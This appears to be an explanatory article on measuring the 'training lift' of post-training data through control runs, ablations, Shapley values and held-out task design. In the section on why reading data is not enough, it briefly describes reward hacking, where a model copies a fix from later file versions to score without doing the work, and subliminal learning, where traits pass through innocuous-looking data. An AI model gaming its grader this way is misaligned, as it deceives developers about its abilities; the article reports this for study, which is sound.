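# Measuring the training value of post-training data by the lift it produces on held-out tasks

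## What training lift is and why developers measure it

Training lift is the change in a model's score on unseen tasks caused by training it on a particular dataset. Developers measure it to decide which training data to make, buy or discard. In the simplest version, they train two copies of a model, one with the data and one without it, give both the same test, and subtract the score of the copy trained without the data from the other's score.

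Developers use post-training data after pretraining, the stage in which a large language model learns to predict the next word across trillions of words of text, mostly from the web. Pretraining gives the model broad knowledge, but a pretrained model may well continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Post-training teaches the model to follow instructions, write working code or operate other software, mainly through two methods.

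In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses. Dolly-15k, a public dataset typical of those used for SFT, pairs roughly 15,000 instructions, such as a request to summarise a passage, with answers that people wrote. Training adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Each task consists of a prompt and a grader, which scores the attempts and may be a set of tests, a program or another model. Training reinforces whatever the model did in the attempts that scored well. Early in 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and the start-ups that supply them for the research organisation Epoch AI. They give the example of a code repository with a failing test. The prompt tells the model to fix the bug, the model reads and edits the files, and the grader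 runs the tests again. In another task, the model builds a pivot table of revenue by region in a copy of Excel, and the grader compares it with a reference solution. A task set is a collection of such tasks, together with the simulated software they run in.

The two methods overlap, because a lab can save a successful attempt at an RL task and use it as an SFT example. One good attempt is enough for SFT, as an interviewee pointed out to Barber and Denain, whereas RL needs several attempts at the same task with different scores.

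### The definition

Lift has a compact formula:

L(D) = S(train(M, C + D), T) − S(train(M, C), T)

D is the data under test. M is the model before this training. C is any other data used in the same training, which may be a large mixture or nothing. "Train" covers the whole recipe, including the method, the learning rate, and the number of passes over the data. T is a set of held-out tasks, which the developer keeps out of training and out of every choice made along the way. S is the rule that turns a model's performance on T into a number, usually the percentage it gets right. The second term of the subtraction is the control run's score. For RL, D is a task set instead of a file of responses, and the rest of the formula is unchanged.

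Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in *DataPrep-Bench* that fits the formula almost term by term. They gave textbooks to a range of AI systems, had each write question-and-answer pairs from them, and tested whether training on the pairs improved a small model. In one case, M was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. C was Dolly-15k, and D was a set of finance questions and answers that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote directly from the books. T was three finance benchmarks, and S was the average score across them.

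| Benchmark | Control run (Dolly-15k only) | With the finance data added | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPA-KQA | 57.6 | 37.6 | −20.0 |
| FinEval-KR | 59.4 | 39.6 | −19.8 |
| XFinBench | 56.3 | 55.9 | −0.4 |
| Average | 57.8 | 44.4 | −13.4 |

Training on finance data made the Qwen model 13.4 points worse at finance. When Liang and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B as the starting model, its average rose from 15.1 to 28.4, a lift of +13.3. Qwen still outscored Llama by 16 points after training, so anyone who compared final scores without a control run would have concluded that the data had helped Qwen.

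The figure of −13.4 therefore depends on M, C, T and the recipe as well as the dataset, and a change in any of them can move it, sometimes enough to change its sign. The finance experiment shows this for M, and the clearest case for C comes from pretraining. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) took training mixes made from several collections of web text and replaced a third of each mix with reputable sources, including Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. The substitution raised the average benchmark score by 2.2 points with C4, a lightly filtered web collection, but lowered it by 1.2 with their own heavily filtered collection, because there the reputable sources displaced better text. D also adds little when C already covers what it contains.

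The choice of T matters as much. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on a model for mathematics and search, describes fine-tuning one checkpoint on differently filtered versions of the model's SFT data. Strict filtering removed about 45% of the examples and raised the mean score over six benchmarks from 67.78 to 68.83. The developers took this as support for quality over volume. But the score on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, rose by 10.1 points, while the score on HumanEval+, a coding benchmark, fell by 6.2. On this evidence, a developer who wanted a coding assistant should have kept the examples that the filter removed.

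An older, theoretical version of this point appears in *Data Shapley* (2019), which proposed a way to value individual training examples. It holds that an example has no value apart from the learning algorithm, the performance metric and the rest of the training data. Its measure, borrowed from game theory, is the change in score from adding an example to a subset of the remaining data, averaged over all possible subsets. This splits credit fairly, but calculating it exactly is infeasible at scale. To value one of twenty datasets this way, a developer would have to consider 524,288 subsets of the other nineteen. Lift uses only the comparison in which C is the mixture the developer intends to use, which is the relevant one for deciding whether to add D to that mixture.

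### Why reading the data is not enough

Reading a sample of the data costs far less than two training runs and catches broken files, wrong answers and obvious copying, but it has a poor record of predicting lift.

To test human judgement, Li and colleagues asked 16 graduate students and professors in AI to mark about 500 web documents as good or bad material for training a language model. They then measured how closely various automatic filters agreed with these judgements, and trained a model on the documents each filter kept. The filter that agreed best with the people produced a model that scored about 28.5. Several simple text classifiers that agreed with them less well produced models that scored above 31, and the classifiers behind the best and worst of these models matched the human judgements about equally. The experiment shows that experts who know what the data is for can still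 fail to pick the useful part, but it does not settle the matter for post-training, because it used pretraining text and the judges agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

*DataPrep-Bench* gives more direct evidence about post-training data. It used real textbooks, and most of the systems that turned them into questions had instructions to be faithful to the source, varied and self-contained. All twelve construction methods nevertheless lowered the average science score on both starting models. On Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 13.2 to between 3.1 and 9.3. Since the control run used the same Dolly-15k data, Liang and colleagues attribute the losses to the added questions and answers. The averages don't show whether the models lost knowledge or only picked up a worse way of answering. Textbooks can still be a useful source. On finance, a multi-step pipeline working from the same books gave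 Qwen2.5-7B a lift of +7.0, while the direct approach with Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its score by 13.4.

Cleaning can also remove something useful. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) compared pretraining on raw and cleaned text across 18 benchmarks. Cleaned text did clearly better on some, but raw text did better on tests of everyday situations and physical common sense, from the start of training.

A stranger case is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that contains no visible trace of it. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) ran a similar experiment with preferences for 30 colours and found that students often shifted towards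 the teacher's colour or a related one. Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) ties it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. A reviewer who read every line of the numbers would have found nothing to object to, and presumably would find nothing even if the trait were harmful.

An RL task can have a clear prompt and a correct grader and still be useless, because a model that always or never solves it gets no signal about which approach works better. A flawed grader does harm. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that their first requirement of a task is resistance to reward hacking, where the model earns a high score without doing the work. For instance, in a badly prepared code repository, the model can look up later versions of the files and copy the fix. Such flaws may become apparent only after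 many attempts.

The word "quality" is part of the trouble, because people use it for correctness, fluency, difficulty and much else. In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) instead ask what predicts usefulness under a fixed training budget. They sort examples by a simple metric, divide them into low, middle and high groups of about equal length, and fine-tune on each group separately. The response ratio, which measures how much of an example is answer, held up best. Quality scores of this kind take much less compute than a full training run, but developers still need training runs to check whether the scores predict usefulness.

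### What the data costs

A task set is expensive to build and more expensive to use. Most people who discussed prices with Barber and Denain put a single RL task at $200 to $2,000. They rarely mentioned figures as high as $20,000, and those were for very complex software engineering tasks. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, and exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. Simulated software adds about $20,000 for a copy of an ordinary website and around $300,000 for a good replica of a product like Slack. Much of the money pays for expert time. At the rates reported in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), five hours of a lawyer's work would cost $2,000.

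Specialised start-ups make many of these tasks, as do older data-labelling companies such as Mercor and Surge, and the labs have been moving more of the work in-house. According to the interviewees, the bottleneck is quality control at scale, because finding experts is easier than making sure that they do the work themselves and that someone competent checks it. One lab researcher complained of "a large amount of useless bad environments", many of them buggy website clones generated with AI and not examined closely.

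Then comes the compute. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of $2,400 per task, which comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. The calculation assumes that one attempt takes 500,000 tokens (word fragments) at $15 per million, that the model makes 64 attempts at each task, and that the lab reuses the task in five training runs:

500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 = $480 per run, and $480 × 5 = $2,400

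This estimate was a forecast for the following year by Mechanize, a company that builds RL tasks and gains if labs pay more for them. It is also sensitive to its inputs, dropping to $480 at 100,000 tokens per attempt, which Erdil and colleagues gave as the average for frontier tasks at the time. It is best read as an order of magnitude. Even so, a developer who buys 1,000 tasks at the prices above would spend $200,000 to $2 million on them and, at $2,400 a task, another $2.4 million training on them, and would lose both sums if the tasks were worthless.

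*AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a feature in the business outlet Huxiu (虎嗅), reports that model developers in China now calculate the return on the data they buy, run their own training comparisons and blacklist suppliers whose data turns out to be a mess. It says a record of a user's actions in an application can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, and a full record of a work process for about 10,000.

### From ablations to data benchmarks

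Developers measure lift with a type of comparison called an ablation. The word comes from animal experiments in which researchers remove brain tissue and observe which abilities suffer. Machine learning researchers remove a component of an AI system, such as a layer or a data source, and measure how much performance drops. For a long time they mostly ablated parts of models and algorithms and treated the dataset as given.

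*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that fixes the model, the training code and the compute, and lets participants change only the data. Participants in the main track select from a pool of 12.8 billion captioned images, train a standard image-recognition model on their selection, and test it on 38 tasks. To compare large and small selections fairly, the rules fix how many examples the model processes in training, so a selection half the size gets twice as many passes. At the largest scale, a model trained on the best filtered selection scored 6.9 points higher on ImageNet, a standard image test, than one trained on the unfiltered pool, even though it had fewer distinct images. A year later, *DataComp-LM* applied the same design to text, with 53 tests and models of up to seven billion parameters.

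*OpenDataArena* (2025), a platform from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, applied the same approach to post-training data, on the principle that only an improvement in a model demonstrates the value of data. The team fine-tuned common base models on more than 120 public datasets, one at a time and with identical settings, in over 600 training runs. In the formula, C is empty. The team calls the result a dataset's "intrinsic value", which goes too far, because its own experiments found that the most helpful datasets vary from model to model.

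The same design now appears in narrower settings. *MetaCurate* (2026) compares ways of selecting recorded sessions of AI coding agents. It caps each selection at 1,000 sessions, trains on each with the same settings, and tests on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) gives the selection to AI agents, which can change the dataset but not the training settings.

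Developers of complete models cannot afford a full run for every candidate, so they test data in stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) first tested single data sources in short runs of 5 to 10 billion tokens. After enough of these runs, it trained on whole candidate mixtures of 100 billion tokens to see how the sources performed together. It then applied SFT to the resulting models to check whether mixtures that looked good before post-training did worse after it.

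## Choosing the control run

The same trained model can show a large lift or almost none, depending on the control run. Suppose a lab is considering buying a dataset, D. Its starting model scores 40 on the held-out tasks. Training on the lab's existing data raises the score to 50, and training on the existing data plus D raises it to 53. Replacing D with an equal amount of extra data of the kind the lab already has gives 52. The lab's final mixture, which includes D and several other new datasets, scores 56 with D and 55.5 without it.

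| Comparison | Lift | What the lift measures |
|---|---|---|
| Existing data plus D (53), starting model (40) | +13 | The effect of the whole round of training |
| Existing data plus D (53), existing data alone (50) | +3 | The effect of adding D |
| Existing data plus D (53), existing data plus more of the same (52) | +1 | The advantage of D over an equal amount of ordinary data |
| Final mixture (56), final mixture without D (55.5) | +0.5 | What D still contributes once everything else is in |

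All four figures are correct. A seller has good reason to quote the figure of 13, but a buyer should care about the figure of 1 if they can get additional ordinary data free.

### The untrained starting model

Testing the starting model takes no extra training, and it is the only way to find out whether the training helped. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) examined methods that search a large pool of instruction data for the examples closest to a few samples of a target task. They found that papers on these methods often omit the starting model, and that in some settings even the strongest methods failed to beat it. Without that baseline, the method that scores best in a comparison may only have harmed the model less than the others did.

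With this control, the measured lift includes the effect of everything that changed during training, not only the data. *Rescuing Your Pruning* (2026) separates some of these effects for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images. Discarding most of the tokens that represent an image makes such a model faster but lowers its accuracy, and post-training restores some of that accuracy. With one method that keeps 10% of the image tokens, post-training raised the score from 44.1 to 64.7, on a scale where the original model with all its tokens scores 100. When the researchers instead trained the model on the same data with all the image tokens, and discarded tokens only during the test, it scored 50.1. The data therefore accounts for 6.0 points of the 20.6-point gain, and practice with the reduced images accounts for the other 14.6.

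In ordinary fine-tuning, some of the gain over the original model can come from learning the answer format the test requires. When RL follows SFT, the lift from RL is measured against the fine-tuned model, because a comparison with the pretrained model would attribute gains from SFT to the RL task set.

### The same mixture without the data

*DataPrep-Bench* avoids part of this problem by including Dolly-15k in every run and using Dolly-15k alone as the control. The added data came from twelve systems: two versions of a pipeline called DataFlow, three language models given a simple prompt, and seven AI agents. Each system produced a dataset for each of six domains, and Liang and colleagues trained a separate model on each dataset and then tested it.

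| Domain | Qwen2.5-7B: control | With added data | Runs below control | Llama-3.1-8B: control | With added data | Runs below control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 23.6 | 17.8 to 25.5 | 7 of 12 | 11.7 | 5.8 to 11.0 | 12 of 12 |
| General knowledge | 77.7 | 75.9 to 78.2 | 5 of 12 | 67.1 | 47.4 to 52.9 | 12 of 12 |
| Finance | 57.8 | 41.9 to 64.8 | 10 of 12 | 15.1 | 27.4 to 36.5 | 0 of 12 |
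| Law | 74.5 | 56.5 to 77.2 | 5 of 12 | 69.5 | 69.8 to 76.4 | 0 of 12 |
| Medicine | 36.3 | 29.1 to 43.8 | 9 of 12 | 20.4 | 29.9 to 36.1 | 0 of 12 |
| Science | 27.9 | 19.8 to 26.8 | 12 of 12 | 13.2 | 3.1 to 9.3 | 12 of 12 |

Added data lowered the average in 84 of the 144 cases. The largest gain was in finance, where Llama rose from 15.1 to 36.5 with data from the DataFlow-Skill version of the pipeline. On MMLU-Redux, the general-knowledge test, Llama fell from 67.1 to about 50 whichever system wrote the data. The models that fell had trained on questions written from general web text. Liang and colleagues don't report how the finance models did on MMLU-Redux, so these scores don't show whether the finance data reduced general knowledge.

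With Llama, the twelve datasets in each domain either all beat the control or all fall below it, although very different systems wrote them and their sizes range from a few hundred examples to more than 350,000. If data quality drove the results, some datasets would presumably help and others hurt, as they do for Qwen in most domains. In finance, two of the agents wrote only 249 examples each, less than 2% of the examples in the run, and Llama still gained 14.2 points from one set and 15.2 from the other. So few examples cannot teach much accountancy, so the gains may well come from learning how to answer exam questions.

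The most likely explanation for the control's low scores on PIQA and MMLU-STEM is that it often failed to give its answer in a form that the grader accepted. PIQA, a test of everyday physics, normally offers two answers to each question, so guessing would score about 50. The control, Llama trained on Dolly-15k, scored 11.4. It scored 25.3 on MMLU-STEM, about what guessing would earn on questions with four options. Yet the same model reached 67.1 on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the test from which MMLU-STEM takes its questions, when the prompt included five solved examples.

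Scores for the untrained starting models would help show whether Dolly-15k caused this weakness or failed to fix it, but Liang and colleagues report none in the results or appendices. They sensibly added Dolly-15k because neither starting model had learned to follow instructions, but the resulting control could still be weaker than the model it came from. Some of Llama's 21.4-point lift in finance may only make up for a weak control. Readers of a result like this should first look for the untrained model's score, ideally one obtained with solved examples in the prompt.

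### An equal amount of other data

Adding a dataset changes both what the model learns from and how much training it gets. To separate the two, a developer can give the control run the same amount of other data.

To test whether a selection method beats careless selection, the control run should use a random sample from the same pool. Nayak and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on selections of 500 to 10,000 examples and compared the results with those from random samples of the same size, averaged over three samples. Random samples often did as well as popular selection methods or better, especially at the larger sizes. The methods helped most when the selections were small. This is consistent with a bound Nayak and colleagues derived under simplifying assumptions, which shows that the largest possible advantage over random sampling shrinks as the selection grows. A seller who charges for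 careful selection should therefore show a gain over a random sample at the size the buyer intends to use.

The natural control for a newly acquired dataset is more training on the existing mixture. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing each new source for midtraining, the stage between pretraining and post-training, by training smaller models on half new data and half existing mixture. The matching control would be a run of the same length on the existing mixture alone. A 50% share makes the effect of a new source easier to see, but the measured lift then includes the effect of removing half of the old data. A dataset that fails at 50% may therefore still be worth having at 5%. Reflection AI met this trade-off between new and old data when it added long documents to the later part of midtraining. Scores on long-context tests rose, while scores on other tests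 fell by varying amounts. After trying a range of proportions, the developers kept 35% of the mixture for data from earlier stages.

A developer can use several controls at once. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) tests a method that trains on only some of the tokens in each example. Its controls are the untrained model, a model trained on all the tokens, and a model trained on randomly chosen tokens in the same proportions. They show whether fine-tuning helps, how much discarding tokens hurts performance, and whether it matters which tokens the method discards.

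### Examples, tokens, steps and compute

"The same amount" can refer to examples, tokens, training steps or compute, and a developer usually cannot match all of them.

The number of examples is the easiest quantity to match but the least informative, because one example may be a single sentence and another a 10,000-token solution. Matching the number of tokens is better, and for a given model it also roughly matches compute, since SFT compute grows roughly in proportion to the tokens processed. A length limit can make matched token counts unequal. *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026) cuts every example off at 2,048 tokens, which shortens some of the long maths solutions in its data. A dataset of long solutions loses more tokens to this limit than one of short solutions, possibly including the final answers.

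A training step is one update of the model's weights, made after processing a batch of examples. If every run makes the same number of passes over its data, runs on larger datasets take more steps. *Model-Aware Data Selection* uses one pass in every run and notes that any rise in score with dataset size therefore mixes the benefits of more data and more updates. This does not affect its comparisons between selections of the same size.

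*DataPrep-Bench* trains for three passes over each training set and doesn't limit how much data a system may write. With batches of 32, the control gets about 1,400 steps, the DataFlow-Skill finance run about 6,100, and the largest science run about 34,500. Liang and colleagues defend this by saying that developers normally run such a system to completion, so the amount it writes is part of what they are judging. That is fair if the aim is to choose a system, but it doesn't show whether a difference comes from the content of the data or the length of the training. In at least one case, long training is not to blame, since Qwen's worst science score came from a set of only 2,547 examples.

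Matching the number of steps creates a different problem, because a small dataset then has to repeat. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Olmo3-7B on long worked solutions, always with 51,200 updates. One pass over 51,200 examples gave an average score of 17% on three hard reasoning tests, and 32 passes over 1,600 examples gave 39%. The 1,600 were a random subset of the 51,200, so better selection can't explain the difference. Kopiczko and colleagues tuned the learning rate on the one-pass run, so the settings didn't put that run at an unfair disadvantage. Much of the difference came from the model learning to finish its answers within the length limit, which it did 24% of the time after one pass and 89% after 32. If a seller had offered the 1,600 examples as a "curated" selection, a comparison with matched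 steps would have credited the curation with 22 points that came from repetition.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found the same advantage on Qwen3-14B-Base. With 640 steps in each run, eight passes over 2,500 examples worked better than one pass over 20,000. Eight passes over the 20,000 did better still, which the paper takes as evidence that varied data adds value even when passes and steps are equal. To fit those passes into 640 steps, the researchers raised the batch size from 32 to 256, so that run processed eight times as many examples as the other two and used about eight times the compute. Variety may well have helped, but this comparison cannot separate its effect from that of the extra training.

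In RL, the measured lift can depend on when the developer stops training. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares two sets of maths tasks using the same settings and about the same number of steps. With one set, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose slightly at first, fell sharply after 300 steps, and ended where it had begun, leaving no lift.

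When a developer is deciding whether to buy a dataset, it is usually most useful to match the runs on compute, at the amount the developer would actually use. The number of passes over the data and the stopping point should be chosen separately for each run, including the control, using validation tasks that are not among the held-out ones. This requires more training runs, but using the same settings for both would favour whichever dataset they happened to suit. Reporting the number of examples, tokens and steps for both runs lets readers judge what remains unmatched.

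### The full mixture with one part removed

Once a mixture exists, a developer can remove each part in turn and retrain, a method called leave-one-out. *Data Shapley* writes the value of part i as

value of i = V(all parts) − V(all parts except i)

where V is the score of a model trained on the parts in brackets. This is the same subtraction as for a dataset added to a mixture, except that the mixture now contains every other candidate. With ten parts it takes eleven runs.

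*MixtureVitae* (2025) tested a pretraining mixture by removing parts of it, at a scale of 100 billion tokens. The model trained on the full mixture scored 0.47 on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems. The score fell to 0.41 without the web text and to 0.03 without the instruction and reasoning data, so the model's arithmetic clearly depended on the instruction and reasoning data. Small drops are harder to interpret, because removing any part also makes the mixture smaller or, if the developer keeps the token count fixed, adds more tokens from the other parts.

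*Rescuing Your Pruning* accounts for the change in dataset size by pairing each removal with a control that removes the same number of examples at random. The mixture has about 282,000 examples, and the model again receives a tenth of the usual image tokens.

| Training data | Overall score | Reading documents (DocVQA) | Locating objects (RefCOCO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 89.5 | 66.4 | 73.1 |
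| Without text-reading data | 88.5 | 60.2 | 72.4 |
| Same number removed at random | 88.4 | 65.4 | 70.2 |
| Without object-location data | 71.8 | 65.7 | 8.7 |
| Same number removed at random | 88.4 | 65.2 | 70.9 |

Removing the text-reading data lowered the overall score by one point, and removing the same number of random examples lowered it slightly more. By that measure, the text-reading data was no more useful than other data of the same amount. On the document test, however, removing it lowered the score by 5.2 points more than removing random examples did. Other data could not replace the object-location data.

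A leave-one-out run also uses settings that the developer tuned for the full mixture. *mSFT* (2026) found that excluding even a small part of a training mixture shifted the best stopping points for the remaining tasks by different amounts. If both runs stop at the same step, some of the excluded part's apparent value may come from stopping the smaller run too early or too late.

### Redundant datasets and the Shapley value

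Leave-one-out gives misleading values when datasets overlap. Suppose datasets A and B each add 6 points to a control run when used alone but add only 7 points together, because they train mostly the same skills. Summing their separate gains gives 12 points, which overstates their combined value. But removing either one from the pair lowers the score by only 1 point, so a developer using leave-one-out might drop both as nearly useless and lose 7 points.

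Overlap between datasets can also make it misleading to score each one separately. *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* (Zeng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each dataset pushes a model's weights in a particular direction, and the target direction is (1, 1). Two identical datasets push towards (1, 0.1), and a third pushes towards (0, 1). Each duplicate scores 1.1 for its match with the target and the third dataset scores 1.0, so a buyer choosing the top two would get the same data twice. One duplicate plus 0.9 of the third dataset would match the target exactly.

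The Shapley value, the measure that *Data Shapley* borrowed from game theory, divides the joint gain between the datasets. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to share the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In the version for data, as *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes it, the players are pieces of training data and the payoff is performance on the test. Imagine adding the datasets to the mixture one at a time and recording how much each raises the score when it arrives. A dataset's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order. For n datasets, the formula is

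φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S + i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of datasets that does not include i, from the empty set to all the others. |S| is the number of datasets in S, and v(S) is the lift from training on S, measured against the control with none of them. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the datasets in S come before i. For A there are two orders, each with a weight of one half:

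φ(A) = ½ × (6 − 0) + ½ × (7 − 6) = 3.5

B also gets 3.5, and the two values add up to the pair's 7-point gain. Datasets that contribute equally to every combination get equal values, and a dataset that never changes the score gets zero. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) notes that the Shapley value is the only measure that satisfies the full set of such conditions.

Calculating the Shapley value exactly for n datasets takes 2 to the power n training runs, which is 1,024 for ten datasets and more than a million for twenty. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed ways to approximate it. One common approximation averages over a random sample of the orders in which the datasets can be added. With twenty datasets, a sample of 100 orders needs about 2,000 runs, which is still too many if each run is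 a large fine-tune. With ten datasets, the same sample needs about 1,000 runs, almost as many as the exact calculation.

Shapley values would not settle a purchase even if computing them took no extra runs. Suppose A and B each cost what 3 points are worth to the buyer. Going by their Shapley values of 3.5, the buyer would take both, for a net gain of 1 point. Going by leave-one-out, the buyer would take neither. The best choice is to buy one of them, for a net gain of 3. A developer can find it by testing each dataset alone, adding the best one to the mixture, and repeating this with the remaining datasets, using the new mixture as the control. For ten datasets this takes at most 55 runs besides the original control. It can miss datasets that help only in combination, so any pair that seems likely to do so needs its own run.

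## Designing the held-out tasks

A model trained on 1,000 bug fixes may have become better at programming, or it may only have learned how one company words its bug reports. Whether a developer can tell which happened depends on how much the held-out tasks differ from the training data.

### Distance from the training data

| Held-out tasks | What they may share with the training tasks | What a gain shows |
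|---|---|---|
| New tasks from the same source | Authors, tools, templates and grader | The training worked, and the model got better at this kind of task |
| New repositories or simulated workplaces | Task format, style of grading and harness | The skill does not depend on knowing one codebase or company |
| An outside benchmark in the same format | The kind of work, and often the harness | The skill carries over to other people's tasks and graders |
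| An unfamiliar harness | The tasks themselves | The skill carries over to other tools and prompts |
| A longer time horizon | The individual steps | The model can keep the work on course for longer |
| Another domain | General working habits | Training changed how the model works, beyond its knowledge of the subject |

The harness, horizon and domain of a held-out task can change independently, so the task may be close to the training data in one respect and far from it in another.

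A model's measured lift can vary widely with how closely the held-out tasks resemble the training tasks. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained the open model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsers. On 40 held-out tasks from the same collection, its score rose from 10.0 to 27.5. It gained 9.6 points on Toolathlon, an outside benchmark that shares some tool software with the training tasks, and 5.3 and 3.5 points on two other tests of tool use. The training set contained no software engineering, yet the model also gained 5.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of problems in real code repositories, and 2.8 on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, report the same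 5.8 points from what appears to be the same run, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

Mehta and colleagues treat the 17.5-point gain on their own tasks only as a check that the training pipeline works. A model can raise its score by learning quirks of the tool descriptions, the templates or the grader, and new tasks from the same source have the same quirks.

The gap can be much wider. *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg et al., 2026) generated 3,255 command-line tasks automatically and used them for RL. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 10.7% to 53.3% on held-out tasks from the same generator, but only from 2.2% to 3.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, or about one more of its 89 human-written tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 was also harder, included specialised subjects such as cryptanalysis, and allowed 64 turns where training had allowed 16, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered most.

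Simulated workplaces need similar care. In Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, training in a simulated customer-support department raised a model's score on held-out tasks from 25.37% to 36.76%. Those tasks came from the same company and used the same tools, so they could not show whether the model would cope in a different company. Gains of 4.5 to 7.4 points on outside benchmarks are better evidence that it would. Training in one environment can also lower scores in another. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), training 7B models on BabyAI, a navigation game, cut their score on the simulated shop WebShop from 28.59 to 10.25.

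To isolate the effect of the harness, a developer can keep the test tasks fixed and change only the harness. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) did this with an assistant model and the benchmark ClawEval:

| Harnesses used in training | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| All three | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

Training under ZeroClaw alone added 13.5 points under ZeroClaw but only 3.3 and 4.6 under the two unfamiliar harnesses. Larger gains were possible under Codex, where training under all three harnesses added 20.3 points. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller effect. Two versions of RL raised an 8-billion-parameter model's solve rate by an average of 0.48 and 0.77 points under the four training harnesses, and changed it by −0.03 and +0.13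 points under a fifth harness not used in training.

In the same experiment, average solve rates under the best and worst of the four training harnesses differed by 7.13 points, about ten times the gain from training. Both scores in a lift calculation must therefore come from the same harness. *LEGO-RL* (2026) does this, reporting gains of 6.4, 5.8 and 9.4 points under three coding agents, each measured from the starting model's score under that agent. The starting scores ranged from 57.2 to 64.0. Subtracting the lowest starting score from the highest trained score would have given a lift of 13.2 points.

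Generated problems allow finer control over how the test tasks differ from the training tasks. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) had models write programs that simulate bouncing balls. One test used smaller containers than the training problems, which caused more collisions. Another combined rotating boxes with rotating objects, which the model had practised separately. A third used special starting conditions that produce perfectly periodic motion. Skills learned through RL carried over to harder and combined problems, though less well as complexity increased. They mostly failed to carry over to problems that needed a qualitatively different solution. A test set made only of harder versions of the training tasks would not have revealed that failure.

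### Splitting by source

Holding out a random tenth of the tasks, which is the usual method, fails when groups of tasks are closely related. Suppose a set has 1,000 tasks from 50 code repositories, 20 from each. A random tenth contains about two tasks from each repository and leaves about 18 in training. The model can then do better on the test by learning where each repository keeps its settings and how its functions fit together, even though no test task appears in the training data.

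*SWE-smith* (2025) measured this effect. One copy of a 7-billion-parameter coding model learned from 700 worked solutions to bugs in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and another from 700 solutions spread over 100 repositories. On 22 later SymPy tasks, the first copy solved 21.2% and the second 13.6%. The difference is less than two tasks, so its size is uncertain. But extra training on SymPy also raised the score of a stronger starting model, from 33.3% to 42.4%. The SymPy training data came from a version of the code older than the test tasks, so the model could not have copied their fixes.

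Templates cause the same problem. IFEval, a popular test of following instructions exactly, builds its prompts from 25 templates, such as a limit on the number of sentences. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which uses 58 new constraints. The model TÜLU-3-8B scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. Part of the gap must reflect difficulty, because Pyatkin and colleagues chose demanding constraints. In a more direct experiment, they kept the templates and changed only the numbers. For instance, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences was tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on different ranges consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's own ranges. If a random split puts the same templates and ranges in both the training and test sets, the measured lift includes the benefit of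 familiarity with them.

Each source of tasks should go entirely to training or entirely to testing. A source may be a repository, a template, a textbook, a simulated company or a task author, and the right unit is the largest group of tasks that share something the model could memorise. When a single repository has to supply both training and test tasks, related code should stay on the same side of the split. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) keeps each class, a unit of code that can inherit functions from others, on the same side as its ancestors and descendants.

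Splitting by source is awkward when one source dominates. In the SWE-Proof task set from *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), one repository supplies nearly half the tasks. The paper divides that repository's tasks between the training and held-out sets and assigns every other repository entirely to one set. Of the 109 held-out code-generation tasks, 47 come from the divided repository and 62 from repositories absent from training. Reporting results for the two groups separately gives a rough idea of how much of the gain depends on familiar code, although the groups may also differ in difficulty.

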